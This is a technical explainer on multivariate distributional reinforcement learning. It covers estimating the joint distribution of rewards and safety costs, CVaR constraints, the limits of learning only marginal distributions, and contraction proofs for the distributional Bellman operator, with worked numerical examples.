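# Estimating the joint distribution of several rewards and costs in reinforcement learning

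## Background: reward, cost and the distribution of outcomes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring a high numerical reward. Most work in the field uses one reward signal and studies its average, but many tasks have several outcomes that matter. A delivery robot drops off parcels but may also bump into people, and a medical treatment has an effect, side effects and a price. Multivariate distributional reinforcement learning estimates the joint probability distribution of such long-run outcomes. This distribution can be used to estimate how often serious harm occurs and whether the harmful runs are also the ones in which the task went badly.

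### Policies, trajectories and returns

The usual mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for what happens next. At each step the agent observes the state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. In principle this assumption restricts little, because the state can include any history that matters.

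A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. Following a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, a sequence of states, actions and rewards. If the task has an end, a complete trajectory is called an episode. Two runs of the same policy usually differ because both the environment and the policy can involve chance.

The return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards:

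G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on, and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum finite when a trajectory never ends (provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded), and it puts more weight on early rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction stops at each step.

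The return is random because the trajectory is random. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Policy evaluation means estimating the outcomes of a fixed policy. Many control methods, which search for a better policy, run policy evaluation as an inner step.

### Temporal-difference learning

A simple way to estimate V(s), called Monte Carlo estimation, is to run the policy from s many times and average the returns. Each return is the sum of many random rewards, so the average converges slowly, and the learner cannot update its estimates until an episode ends.

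Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, avoids the wait. It uses the fact that the return from now equals the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step. After a single observed step from s to s′ with reward r, the learner makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where η is a small step size. Suppose the current estimates are V(s) = 10 and V(s′) = 12, with γ = 0.9, and the observed reward is 1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8. With η = 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 10.18.

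The target combines one observed step with V(s′), the learner's own current estimate of the next state's value. This is called bootstrapping. TD learning converges to the correct values under suitable conditions when the learner stores a separate value for each state in a table, but it can diverge when a neural network replaces the table, because the update does not follow the gradient of any fixed objective. This problem is worse when the learner bootstraps a whole distribution.

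### Costs and the constrained problem

The common way to bring safety into this picture is a second signal. Alongside the reward, every step yields a cost, a number that is zero when nothing bad happens and positive when something does. In Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, the cost in navigation tasks counts safety violations at each step, and in locomotion tasks it is 1 for every step above a speed threshold. Adding costs and limits on them to an MDP gives a constrained MDP. The standard problem is then:

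maximise the expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ b,

where b is the budget.

Many algorithms turn this into a single objective, the expected reward minus λ times the amount by which expected cost exceeds b. They raise the multiplier λ when the estimated mean cost is above b and lower it when the estimate is below b. The adjustment depends only on the mean, so two policies with the same mean cost produce the same adjustment, even if their costs are distributed differently across episodes.

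An expected-cost limit therefore allows rare episodes with very high costs. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) describe a policy that has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget. If instead one episode in a thousand cost 20,000 and the rest cost almost nothing, the mean would be about 20, still within the budget.

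*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability over the randomness of the learning process, every policy the method executes during learning satisfies the expected-cost limit. Individual trajectories may still exceed that limit, so phrases like "safe with high probability" are easy to misread.

Tetteh and Fleming ran five standard safe-learning algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25 and recorded 100 episodes after each training run. On the one task where they tried all five, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) had a mean cost of 19, but its worst ten episodes averaged 139. This was the only case in their comparison that matched the ten-in-a-hundred example. The other four algorithms exceeded the budget even on average, with mean costs of 47 to 55 and worst-tenth averages of 110 to 229. CPO also barely did the task,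 with a return of 2.9, while the best three algorithms reached about 25. A mean within budget can hide a large tail, and large tails are common on these tasks, but the evidence for trained agents that meet the budget on average and fail in the tail is thin, because it comes from three training runs of one algorithm.

### The distribution of a single return

Distributional reinforcement learning, in its original scalar form, replaces the value V(s) with the full probability distribution of the return from s. To apply the TD idea to distributions, the learner takes its estimated distribution at the next state, multiplies every value in it by γ, adds the observed reward, and moves its estimate at the current state towards the result. The standard textbook is Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland's *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

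A probability distribution can have infinitely many degrees of freedom, so a program has to store an approximation. A categorical representation fixes a list of possible return values in advance and learns the probability of each, as in the C51 algorithm of 2017, which uses 51 values. A quantile representation assigns equal probabilities to a set of values and learns the values.

Much of the early interest in distributional algorithms came not from concern about risk but from their higher scores on standard benchmarks, even though they still chose actions by the mean of the learned distribution. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes predicting the distribution as an auxiliary task that trains the network to distinguish states it might otherwise confuse. The distribution is more directly useful for safety,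 because a learner that has the distribution of cost can limit a feature of it other than the mean.

### Conditional value at risk

The feature that researchers use most is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst given fraction of cases, such as the worst 5%. The worst cases are those with the highest costs or the lowest rewards.

If a policy produces five equally likely episodes with total costs of 0, 0, 5, 15 and 80, its mean cost is 20. The worst 20% of cases is the single episode with a cost of 80, so CVaR at 20% is 80. CVaR at 40% is the mean of the two worst episodes, (15 + 80)/2 = 47.5. The policy therefore meets a budget of 25 on mean cost but exceeds the same budget on CVaR at 40%.

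When the fraction does not fall on a whole number of episodes, the definition takes part of one. The worst 30% consists of the episode at 80, which has weight 0.2, and half the weight of the episode at 15, which comes to 0.1. The answer is (0.2 × 80 + 0.1 × 15)/0.3, or about 58.3. In general, for a cost C and a fraction α,

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1,

where F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile, the smallest value that C stays at or below with probability at least u.

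Papers often give a second formula, the expected cost given that the cost is at or above the (1 − α)-quantile. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), for example, writes it as equal to the integral. The two are equal for continuous distributions but can differ for a handful of episodes. In the example at 30%, the second formula averages 15 and 80 and gives 47.5, while the integral gives 58.3. Since learned distributions usually consist of a finite number of points, the integral is the safer definition to compute with.

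A constraint on CVaR replaces the limit on expected cost with CVaR_α(C) ≤ b. In *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and Weng (2021) set up the constrained problem so that the limit can apply to the mean, the variance, the CVaR, the probability of reaching a bad state, or any other function of the cost distribution that is smooth enough for gradient-based training. Only a limit of zero on the probability of reaching a bad state rules out every bad episode. For example, five episodes with costs of 0, 0, 0, 10 and 36 have a CVaR of 23 at 40%, which meets a budget of 25 even though one episode exceeded it.

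A low tail cost also means little by itself, because an agent can reach zero cost by standing still. Tetteh and Fleming therefore always report tail cost next to the mean return from the same episodes. Readers still cannot tell from these two numbers whether the costly episodes were the successful ones.

### Several returns at once

Making the reward a vector of dimension d keeps that information. At each step the environment produces d numbers, one for each reward or cost signal. The return vector Z is the discounted sum of these vectors along one trajectory. With one reward and one cost, d = 2 and Z = (Z_R, Z_C). In *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation*, Mohammadi, Zheng and Zhu (2026) mention medical treatment policies that balance efficacy, adverse events and cost, which would make d = 3.

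The joint return distribution is the probability distribution of the whole vector Z, including how its components vary together. The marginal distribution of a component is the distribution of that component taken alone. To see the difference, give the five episodes above a reward as well, so that the pairs (Z_R, Z_C) are

(10, 0), (9, 0), (8, 5), (11, 15), (2, 80).

The list of pairs is the joint distribution. The rewards alone (2, 8, 9, 10, 11) are one marginal, and the costs alone (0, 0, 5, 15, 80) are the other. The marginals don't show which reward occurred with which cost. In this list, the task failed in the disastrous episode, which had a cost of 80. If the rewards of the last two episodes were swapped, the disastrous episode would have the highest reward of the five, but both marginals would stay the same. Some, but not all, questions about a policy depend on how rewards and costs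 are paired.

The joint distribution determines the marginals, and the marginals determine the means, but neither relationship holds in reverse. Most work on multiple objectives has focused on the means. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the usual method as estimating a separate expected value for each signal, then combining these values according to some statement of preferences. Scalarization turns the vector into one number, usually by a weighted sum such as Z_R − λZ_C. The multiplier method for constrained problems also does this, with a λ that changes during training.

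The components of Z are discounted sums, because discounting makes the bootstrapped learning rules work over long horizons. Safety evaluations, including Tetteh and Fleming's, usually add up cost over an episode without discounting. This difference can be large, and it affects how to read nearly every safety figure in this literature. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 of a 1,000-step episode adds less than a hundredth of its cost to the discounted total from the start. If a policy's accidents come late, its distribution of Z_C at the starting state can look mild even though its undiscounted cost is high.

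### A short chronology

Scalar distributional methods were already well established when work on the joint distribution began. The main steps since then are these:

- **2018:** Freirich, Meir and Tamar, in *Distributional Multivariate Policy Evaluation and Exploration with the Bellman GAN*, train a neural network to generate samples of the return vector (a preprint, published at the ICML conference in 2019).
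- **2021:** Zhang and colleagues introduce MD3QN, which represents the joint distribution by samples and trains them with a kernel-based distance.
- **2024:** Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, in *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation*, define the distributional successor measure, which describes where trajectories spend their time before anyone has specified a reward.
- **2024:** Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, in *Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, give the first algorithms for joint return distributions that are both computationally tractable and provably convergent.
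- **January 2026:** Mohammadi and colleagues estimate joint returns from logged data by way of kernel embeddings, which represent a distribution as a point in a space of functions.
- **May 2026:** Debes and Tuytelaars, in *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences*, compare joint distributions through their one-dimensional projections.
- **October 2026:** Haußmann and Kandemir, in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, learn the score of the return distribution, meaning the gradient of its log-density, and draw samples from that.

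## When separate distributions for reward and cost are not enough

Learning the marginal distributions of reward and cost separately is enough when a question does not depend on how rewards and costs are paired. Many safe-learning algorithms do something like this, with one critic (a network that estimates returns) for reward and another for cost. If the pairing matters, even perfect knowledge of both marginals does not determine the answer.

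### Two policies with the same marginals

Suppose a robot either completes its task (reward 10) or fails (reward 0), and either does no harm (cost 0) or causes an accident (cost 20). Two policies produce the four possible outcomes with these probabilities:

| Outcome (Z_R, Z_C) | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0), success without harm | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| (10, 20), success with harm | 0 | 0.1 |
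| (0, 20), failure with harm | 0.1 | 0 |
| (0, 0), failure without harm | 0 | 0.1 |

Under both policies, the reward is 10 with probability 0.9 and the cost is 0 with probability 0.9. The marginals are therefore identical, and so are all statistics computed from them. Both policies have a mean reward of 9, a mean cost of 2, a mean net return (reward minus cost) of 7, and a 10% CVaR of cost of 20.

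The net return has a different distribution under each policy. Under A it is 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, so its 10% CVaR is −20. Under B it is 10, 0 or −10, with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so its 10% CVaR is −10. The chance of harm given a high reward is 0 under A and 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 under B.

Neither policy is better in every respect. An operator who must pay for accidents from the same run's earnings would prefer B, because its worst runs are less bad. An operator who discards failed runs and wants the successful ones to be clean would prefer A.

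The effect also occurs when the signals are continuous. One of Haußmann and Kandemir's test problems has two continuous reward signals. Two of the actions give rewards with the same means (2 per step) and variances (0.5), but the covariance between the signals is −0.45 for one action and +0.45 for the other. With γ = 0.95, each component of the return has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of about 2.3 under either action. The sum of the components has a standard deviation of about 1.0 and a 5% CVaR of about 77.9 when the covariance is negative, compared with about 4.4 and 70.9 when it is positive.

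### How far the marginals narrow the answer

The marginals still rule out a good deal. For any two events E and F, the Fréchet bounds are

max(0, P(E) + P(F) − 1) ≤ P(E and F) ≤ min(P(E), P(F)).

The upper bound holds because E and F cannot both occur more often than either one does. The lower bound holds because the probability that at least one of them fails is at most the probability that E fails plus the probability that F fails, so both occur with probability at least 1 minus that sum.

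Suppose high reward and no harm each have probability 0.9. The probability of high reward without harm is then between 0.8 and 0.9. Policy B attains the lower end and policy A the upper end, so the marginal probabilities alone cannot give a tighter interval.

In this example, the only missing number is q, the probability of success with harm, which can be anywhere from 0 (policy A) to 0.1 (policy B). Given q, the marginals fix the other three probabilities, and the 10% CVaR of net return is −20 + 100q. An analyst who assumed that reward and cost are independent would set q = 0.09 and get −11, which is close to the true value for B (−10) but far from the one for A (−20). The assumption gets riskier as events get rarer. If failure and harm each occur once in a thousand runs, the probability of both in the same run can be anywhere from zero to one in a thousand, but assuming independence gives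 one in a million.

A user who only wants a guarantee can work with the worst case. For any joint distribution,

CVaR_α(Z_C − Z_R) ≤ CVaR_α(Z_C) + CVaR_α(−Z_R),

where all three terms treat high values as bad. The right-hand side needs only the marginals. Equality holds when the highest costs fall in the runs with the lowest rewards, an arrangement called comonotonic. In the example the right-hand side is 20 + 0 = 20, which policy A attains. Dhara, Das and Natarajan (2017), in *Worst-Case Expected Shortfall with Univariate and Bivariate Marginals*, start from this kind of bound ("expected shortfall" is the name for CVaR in finance) and tighten it with expert information about pairs of variables. As confidence in that information vanishes, their bound returns to the comonotonic one.

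The drawback is that a worst-case limit also rejects safe policies. If the limit on the 10% CVaR of net loss were 15, policy B would meet it with a CVaR of 10, but a user who knew only the marginals would have to reject both policies. With many components, the gap between the worst case and the actual risk can become very large. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) gives an example with 1,000 borrowers, each with a 1% chance of default and with correlations below 0.1. The worst-case 99.9% quantile of total defaults is 50 times the quantile that applies if no once-in-a-thousand-years event has yet occurred.

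### Quantities that depend on the pairing

These are the joint quantities that a user is most likely to want, with their values for the two policies:

| Quantity | Definition used here | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint event probability | P(Z_R ≥ 10 and Z_C ≤ 0) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Expected cost given high reward | mean of Z_C over runs with Z_R ≥ 10 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Covariance | E[Z_R Z_C] − E[Z_R] E[Z_C] | −18 | 2 |
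| CVaR of a weighted sum | 10% CVaR of Z_R − Z_C | −20 | −10 |
| Tail dependence | chance that Z_R is in its lowest 10% when Z_C is in its highest 10% | 1 | 0 |

A joint event probability often appears as a constraint. If a user requires a high reward in at least 85% of runs and, separately, no harm in at least 85% of runs, both policies pass, and the marginals are enough to check this. If the user requires both properties together in at least 85% of runs, only policy A passes. Any of these quantities is much harder to estimate when the harm is rare.

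Covariance is the easiest of them to estimate, and it gives the variance of any weighted sum, but it can be misleading about extremes. *The joint distribution of stock returns is not elliptical* (Chicheportiche and Bouchaud, 2010) defines tail dependence for each combination of tails. The mixed version is the one that matters for safety. It is the probability that one variable falls below its (1 − p)-quantile given that the other exceeds its p-quantile. The limit as p approaches 1 describes the most extreme cases.

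For two jointly Gaussian variables, this limit is zero unless they are perfectly correlated. For variables with a joint Student distribution, which has heavier tails, the limit is positive even at zero correlation. Chicheportiche and Bouchaud attribute this to a shared source of volatility. An extreme value of one variable is a sign that the volatility is high, which makes an extreme value of the other more likely. A wet floor could have a similar effect on a robot, making failures and collisions more likely in the same episodes. An estimate of the covariance alone would not distinguish the Gaussian case from the Student case.

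### Which questions need what

For a large class of questions there is an exact test. Suppose the user assigns a score u(Z_R, Z_C) to each run and wants the expected score. Going from policy A to policy B moves probability from the pairs (10, 0) and (0, 20) to the pairs (10, 20) and (0, 0), 0.1 each. The expected score therefore changes by

0.1 × [u(10, 20) + u(0, 0) − u(10, 0) − u(0, 20)].

Any two joint distributions on finitely many points with the same marginals differ by a series of such exchanges. The marginals therefore determine the expected score exactly when the bracket is zero for every choice of values, which means that the score has the form f(Z_R) + g(Z_C). If f and g are also linear, the mean reward and mean cost are enough. We need the joint distribution if the score has any interaction between reward and cost, such as a score of 1 if the run succeeded without harm and 0 otherwise.

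The means are also enough for a non-linear score if the user applies it after averaging. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, distinguish the utility of the average outcome from the average utility of each outcome. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about average power use, throughput and latency, and can apply any function to those averages. A patient undergoes a treatment once, so the patient cares about the average utility over the possible outcomes.

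The two criteria agree for linear utilities but can rank two policies in opposite orders for nonlinear ones. In an example from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), one policy has an average return 1.5 times another's on both objectives, but its utility is zero in every episode. This happens when utility is the product of the two returns and each episode earns a return on only one objective.

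A non-linear utility does not necessarily require the joint distribution. In Mertens and colleagues' numerical example, three workers rotate through toxic tasks over 30-day months, and the monthly utility is the sum of three S-shaped functions, one for each worker's total dose. Each function depends on only one worker's dose, so the separate distributions of the three doses are enough to evaluate a given schedule. An employer would need the joint distribution to find the probability that two workers exceed a safe dose in the same month.

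A CVaR limit on cost alone requires only the marginal distribution of cost, since CVaR depends on nothing else. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) presents distributional methods for industrial processes this way, using the CVaR of a single cost distribution. If that is the only constraint and the objective is mean reward, a joint model adds nothing to the evaluation.

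### Learning one weighted sum directly

The CVaR of a weighted sum depends on how reward and cost are paired, but estimating it does not always require a joint model. If the user can state before training that one unit of cost is worth λ units of reward, the learner can replace the two signals at every step with r − λc and run a scalar distributional method. Discounting and adding are linear, so the return of the new signal is exactly Z_R − λZ_C, including any dependence between reward and cost. With λ = 1, an accurate scalar learner would find the CVaRs of −20 and −10.

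This works only for the chosen λ. At λ = 0.5, a success with harm scores 10 − 10 = 0, the same as a harmless failure. For policy B, the learned distribution gives a score of 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. These probabilities don't determine how often harm occurred or what the distribution would be at λ = 1. The multiplier method for constrained problems has the same problem, because the learner has to relearn the scalar distribution every time λ changes.

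Haußmann and Kandemir tested such a learner on a chain of states with a rare catastrophe, giving it the correct weighted sum in advance. On the hardest version of the chain for which they report a full set of questions, it matched their joint method on only one question, the 1% CVaR of that sum.

### The Cramér–Wold theorem

The distribution of one weighted sum of the components does not determine their joint distribution, but Harald Cramér and Herman Wold proved in 1936 that the distributions of all weighted sums do. In *A Calculus Proof of the Cramér-Wold Theorem*, Lyons and Zumbrun (2016) give an equivalent form in terms of half-spaces: the probabilities that w·Z ≥ t, for every weight vector w and every threshold t, determine the joint distribution of Z.

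The usual proof uses the characteristic function of Z, φ(ξ) = E[exp(iξ·Z)], which determines the distribution of Z. The value of φ at ξ depends only on the distribution of the weighted sum ξ·Z, so knowing the distribution of every weighted sum gives φ everywhere. The two marginals correspond to the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are only two of infinitely many directions.

How many directions one needs depends on what else one knows. Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford (2022), in *A Cramér–Wold theorem for elliptical distributions*, collect several results:

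- If the moment generating functions are finite near the origin, any set of directions with positive measure is enough. Bounded per-step signals and γ < 1 guarantee this condition. With one reward and one cost, exact knowledge of Z_R − λZ_C for every λ between 1 and 2 would in principle determine the whole joint distribution.
- For elliptical distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian and the Student, (d² + d)/2 suitable directions suffice and no smaller number does. That is three for d = 2 and 55 for d = 10.
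- In general no finite set suffices. For any finite set of lines in the plane, there is a Gaussian distribution and a different, non-Gaussian one with identical projections on all of those lines.

A learner has only estimates of these distributions, which improve over time. Cholaquidis and Hernández-Banadik (2026) prove a version of the result for this case in *Weak convergence from projections along a positive-measure set of directions*. If the distributions of the weighted sums converge along every direction in a set of positive measure, and the limits have finite moments that determine them, then the joint distributions also converge.

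Sometimes one extra direction goes a long way. The variance of Z_R − Z_C, together with the two marginal variances, gives the covariance:

Cov(Z_R, Z_C) = [Var(Z_R) + Var(Z_C) − Var(Z_R − Z_C)]/2.

For policy A this is (9 + 36 − 81)/2 = −18, and for policy B it is (9 + 36 − 41)/2 = 2. In this example, the distribution of Z_R − Z_C also determines q, and therefore the whole joint distribution. Debes and Tuytelaars use weighted sums of this kind in training, projecting along randomly chosen directions.

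### Evidence that marginals can be enough

*Momba* (Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues, August 2026) contains the most direct comparison between learning marginal distributions and learning the distribution of a weighted sum. The Momba algorithm trains one policy network for many trade-offs by giving it a weight vector ω as input and maximising the expected weighted return for those weights. Its standard critic is categorical, with 101 fixed values, and learns the distribution of the weighted sum ω·Z. For the comparison, Štafa and colleagues replaced this critic with a separate categorical critic for each component. These critics learn the marginals but not how the components vary together.

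The tests covered seven simulated robot tasks, with ten training runs each. The ant has to balance speed in two directions. The half-cheetah, the walker and the swimmer trade forward speed against energy use, and the hopper trades speed against jumping height, with energy use as a third objective in one variant. The seventh task uses a humanoid. Each set of policies was scored by hypervolume, the volume of objective space it covers, measured from zero. Averaged over the tasks, the two kinds of critic performed "nearly identical[ly]", both with Momba's network architecture and with a plain one.

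Momba was a strong baseline for this result. Its hypervolume was about 132% higher than that of CAPQL, the algorithm it builds on, and on the ant task it reached 7.78 million against CAPQL's 1.69 million. Learning a distribution also helped. Plain networks trained with the distributional loss matched or beat Momba's more elaborate networks trained with squared error to predict only means.

The experiment could not have shown a benefit from the joint distribution, however. Momba's objective is ω·E[Z], and

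E[ω·Z] = ω₁E[Z₁] + … + ω_dE[Z_d]

whatever the dependence between the components. The policy update uses only the critics' means. The hypervolume also comes from mean returns, averaged over five episodes for each of 100 weight vectors. Two policies like A and B would get exactly the same score. Štafa and colleagues give this as their reason for skipping the joint distribution: the critic affects the policy only through the weighted mean.

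One also cannot use the Cramér–Wold theorem to build a joint distribution from Momba's standard critic, even though the critic covers a range of weights ω. The theorem requires all the weighted sums for one policy, but each ω has its own policy, so the sums for different ω describe different joint distributions.

A joint critic might still indirectly help an agent that maximizes expected return, by giving the network more to learn from. Zhang and colleagues report that MD3QN, which also chooses actions by expected total reward, outperformed the earlier method HRA on Atari games. But HRA learns only a mean for each source of reward, so this comparison cannot separate the benefit of learning distributions at all from any benefit of learning them jointly.

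## The Bellman equation for a vector of returns

The recursion behind TD learning also holds when the rewards are vectors. For a fixed policy, it gives an equation for the joint return distribution at every state x:

Z(x) = r(x) + γZ(X′) in distribution.

Here r(x) is the vector of rewards and costs at x, X′ is the random next state, and Z(X′) is a return vector drawn from the joint return distribution at X′. "In distribution" means the two sides have the same probability distribution, but they need not be equal in any particular run. The equation looks the same as the scalar one, but all components of Z(X′) must come from the same next state and the same run.

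### One update by hand

The distributional Bellman operator T turns this equation into an update. Write η(x) for the current estimate of the joint distribution at x. With finitely many states, the updated estimate is

(Tη)(x) = Σ P(x′ | x) × [distribution of r(x) + γZ′, with Z′ drawn from η(x′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states x′. The result is a mixture of shrunken and shifted copies of the successors' distributions, each weighted by the probability of reaching that successor.

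Suppose γ = 0.9 and the present reward vector is (1, 0), a reward of 1 and no cost. With probability 0.9 the next state is one from which the return vector is always (10, 0), and with probability 0.1 it is one from which the return vector is always (0, 20). The update gives

- (1, 0) + 0.9 × (10, 0) = (10, 0) with probability 0.9,
- (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 20) = (1, 18) with probability 0.1.

Now suppose a learner updates the reward and cost distributions separately. It correctly finds a reward return of 10 or 1 and a cost return of 0 or 18, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 in both cases. If it then multiplies these marginals to get a joint distribution, the result is wrong:

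| Outcome (Z_R, Z_C) | True probability | Product of marginals |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| (1, 18) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| (10, 18) | 0 | 0.09 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.09 |

The bad outcome occurs in 10% of runs, but the product gives it a probability of 1%. The product also puts 18% of the probability on two outcomes that never occur. The 10% CVaR of net return is −17, while the product gives −8.9.

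In this example neither successor has any randomness of its own. Reward and cost vary together only because they share a next state. In general, when r(x) is fixed, the covariance at x is

γ² × [average covariance at the next state + covariance, across next states, of mean reward return and mean cost return].

Here the first term is zero and the second is −18, so the covariance at x is 0.81 × (−18) = −14.58. A learner with only marginals could get this update right by using the same successor for both streams. It would fail when updating a state that leads to x, because the return at x is random and its marginals don't determine which reward goes with which cost.

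Zhang and colleagues tested how this error affects behaviour in a maze with red, green and blue rewards. The agent had to obtain a return above 0.6 in each colour. Agents that estimated the chance of success from a joint model succeeded clearly more often than agents that multiplied or added the three marginal probabilities.

If the reward vector is random, the operator should draw it jointly with the next state, because the two can depend on each other. For instance, a collision can both add a cost and leave the robot stuck. Zhang and colleagues define their operator with separate draws of the reward vector and the next state, given the present state and action, which would lose this dependence. Gerstenberg, Neininger and Spiegel (2022), in *On solutions of the distributional Bellman equation*, use a joint draw, though for scalar rewards. Algorithms that learn from observed transitions avoid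 the problem, since each transition contains a reward vector and a next state that occurred together.

### Two distances between distributions

To show that repeated updates converge, one needs a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. For distributions μ and ν and a number p ≥ 1,

W_p(μ, ν) = (min E‖X − Y‖^p)^(1/p),

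where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The minimum (strictly, the infimum) is over all couplings, meaning all joint distributions of a pair (X, Y) in which X has distribution μ and Y has distribution ν. A coupling is a transport plan that specifies how much mass goes from each point to each other point.

The W₁ distance between the true result of the update above and the product of its marginals is 1.62. The optimal transport plan moves probability 0.09 from (10, 0) to (1, 0) and another 0.09 from (1, 18) to (10, 18), each over a distance of 9. Comparing only the marginals would give a distance of zero. Since ‖·‖ combines differences in reward and cost, W₁ also depends on the units of each.

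The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares average similarities instead. Let k(x, y) be a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are. Then

MMD²(μ, ν) = E k(X₁, X₂) + E k(Y₁, Y₂) − 2E k(X₁, Y₁),

where X₁ and X₂ are independent draws from μ, and Y₁ and Y₂ are independent draws from ν. (The preprint by Wiltzer and colleagues prints this formula without the square on the left.) An important choice is k(x, y) = −‖x − y‖^α with α between 0 and 2, which gives the energy distance:

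MMD² = 2E‖X₁ − Y₁‖^α − E‖X₁ − X₂‖^α − E‖Y₁ − Y₂‖^α.

MMD² measures how much farther apart two draws are, on average, when they come from different distributions than when they come from the same one. For the two distributions in the table, α = 1 gives MMD² ≈ 0.22 and MMD ≈ 0.47. The exponent α must be below 2, because at α = 2 the formula reduces to twice the squared distance between the means and ignores any other difference between the distributions.

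MMD is easier to compute because it doesn't require searching over transport plans. According to Debes and Tuytelaars, for two sets of n points in several dimensions, standard exact Wasserstein solvers take time on the order of n³ log n, compared with n² for MMD.

Both distances compare distributions at a single state. To compare estimates for all states, the convergence proofs use the largest distance at any state.

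### Contraction in Wasserstein distance

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, one application of T multiplies the largest Wasserstein distance by at most γ. The proof constructs a transport plan for the updated distributions from plans for the old ones:

1. Take two estimates, η₁ and η₂. At each possible next state x′, choose a best coupling of a draw Z₁ from η₁(x′) with a draw Z₂ from η₂(x′), or one as close to best as desired.
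2. Apply the same reward vector to both draws. The difference between the updated points is (r + γZ₁) − (r + γZ₂) = γ(Z₁ − Z₂). The reward cancels, and each transport distance shrinks by the factor γ.
3. Use the same next state for both estimates, and mix the couplings with the transition probabilities. This gives a valid coupling of the two updated distributions at x. Its average cost is no larger than the cost at the worst next state.

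The best coupling gives a distance no larger than this one does, so the distance at x is at most γ times the largest distance before the update. Since this holds for every x, T is a contraction. If the distributions have finite p-th moments, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting estimate. Guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction in distance takes 44 updates when γ = 0.9 and 459 when γ = 0.99.

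The factor doesn't depend on the dimension d, and similar convergence results exist for infinite-dimensional rewards. The update also corrects a wrong initial guess about how rewards and costs are paired, but a learner that multiplies the marginals after every update reintroduces the error each time. The proof requires a fixed policy, because both estimates must share the same next state and action. For updates that also choose the best action, Zhang and colleagues prove only that the expected total return converges.

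### Contraction in MMD

Whether T contracts in MMD depends on the kernel. Wiltzer and colleagues prove contraction for bounded rewards when the kernel comes from a distance-like function ρ(x, y) with these properties:

- **Shift invariance:** adding the same vector to both points leaves ρ unchanged.
- **Homogeneity:** multiplying both points by γ multiplies ρ by γ^c, for some fixed c > 0.
- **Strong negative type:** a technical condition which ensures that the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

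The contraction factor is then γ^(c/2). The energy distance uses ρ(x, y) = ‖x − y‖^α, so c = α and the factor is γ^(α/2).

Each property corresponds to a part of the update. Adding r(x) leaves the MMD unchanged because the MMD is shift-invariant. Scaling the returns by γ multiplies MMD² by γ^α and therefore MMD by γ^(α/2). Mixing over next states cannot raise the MMD above its largest value among those states, because the MMD is the length of a difference between two vectors in a function space, and an average of vectors is never longer than the longest one.

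With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the factor is about 0.949, so a hundredfold reduction takes 88 updates instead of 44. The estimates do not necessarily improve more slowly, because the MMD is not proportional to distance. For two single points a distance D apart, the MMD is √2 × D^(α/2). When D shrinks by the factor γ, as the Wasserstein analysis predicts, the MMD shrinks only by the factor γ^(α/2).

Gaussian kernels fail the homogeneity condition. For example, under the kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²), two point masses 10 apart have an MMD² of 2 − 2e⁻¹⁰⁰. Multiplying the distance by 0.9 changes this to 2 − 2e⁻⁸¹. Both values equal 2 to more than 30 decimal places, so the update barely reduces the MMD. MD3QN sums Gaussian kernels of many widths, some wide enough to make such a change measurable, but it has no contraction proof.

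The three conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Debes and Tuytelaars give a contraction factor of √γ for the multiquadric kernel, −√(1 + h²‖x − y‖²) with h > 0, which is not homogeneous. They also prove contraction for distances that average over one-dimensional projections, provided all signals share one discount factor.

### Separate discount factors for reward and cost

A single γ discounts rewards and costs at the same rate, which may not suit a safety problem. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 contributes less than 1% of its cost to the return. A separate discount factor of 0.999 for costs raises this to 61%, and the reward can keep its shorter horizon.

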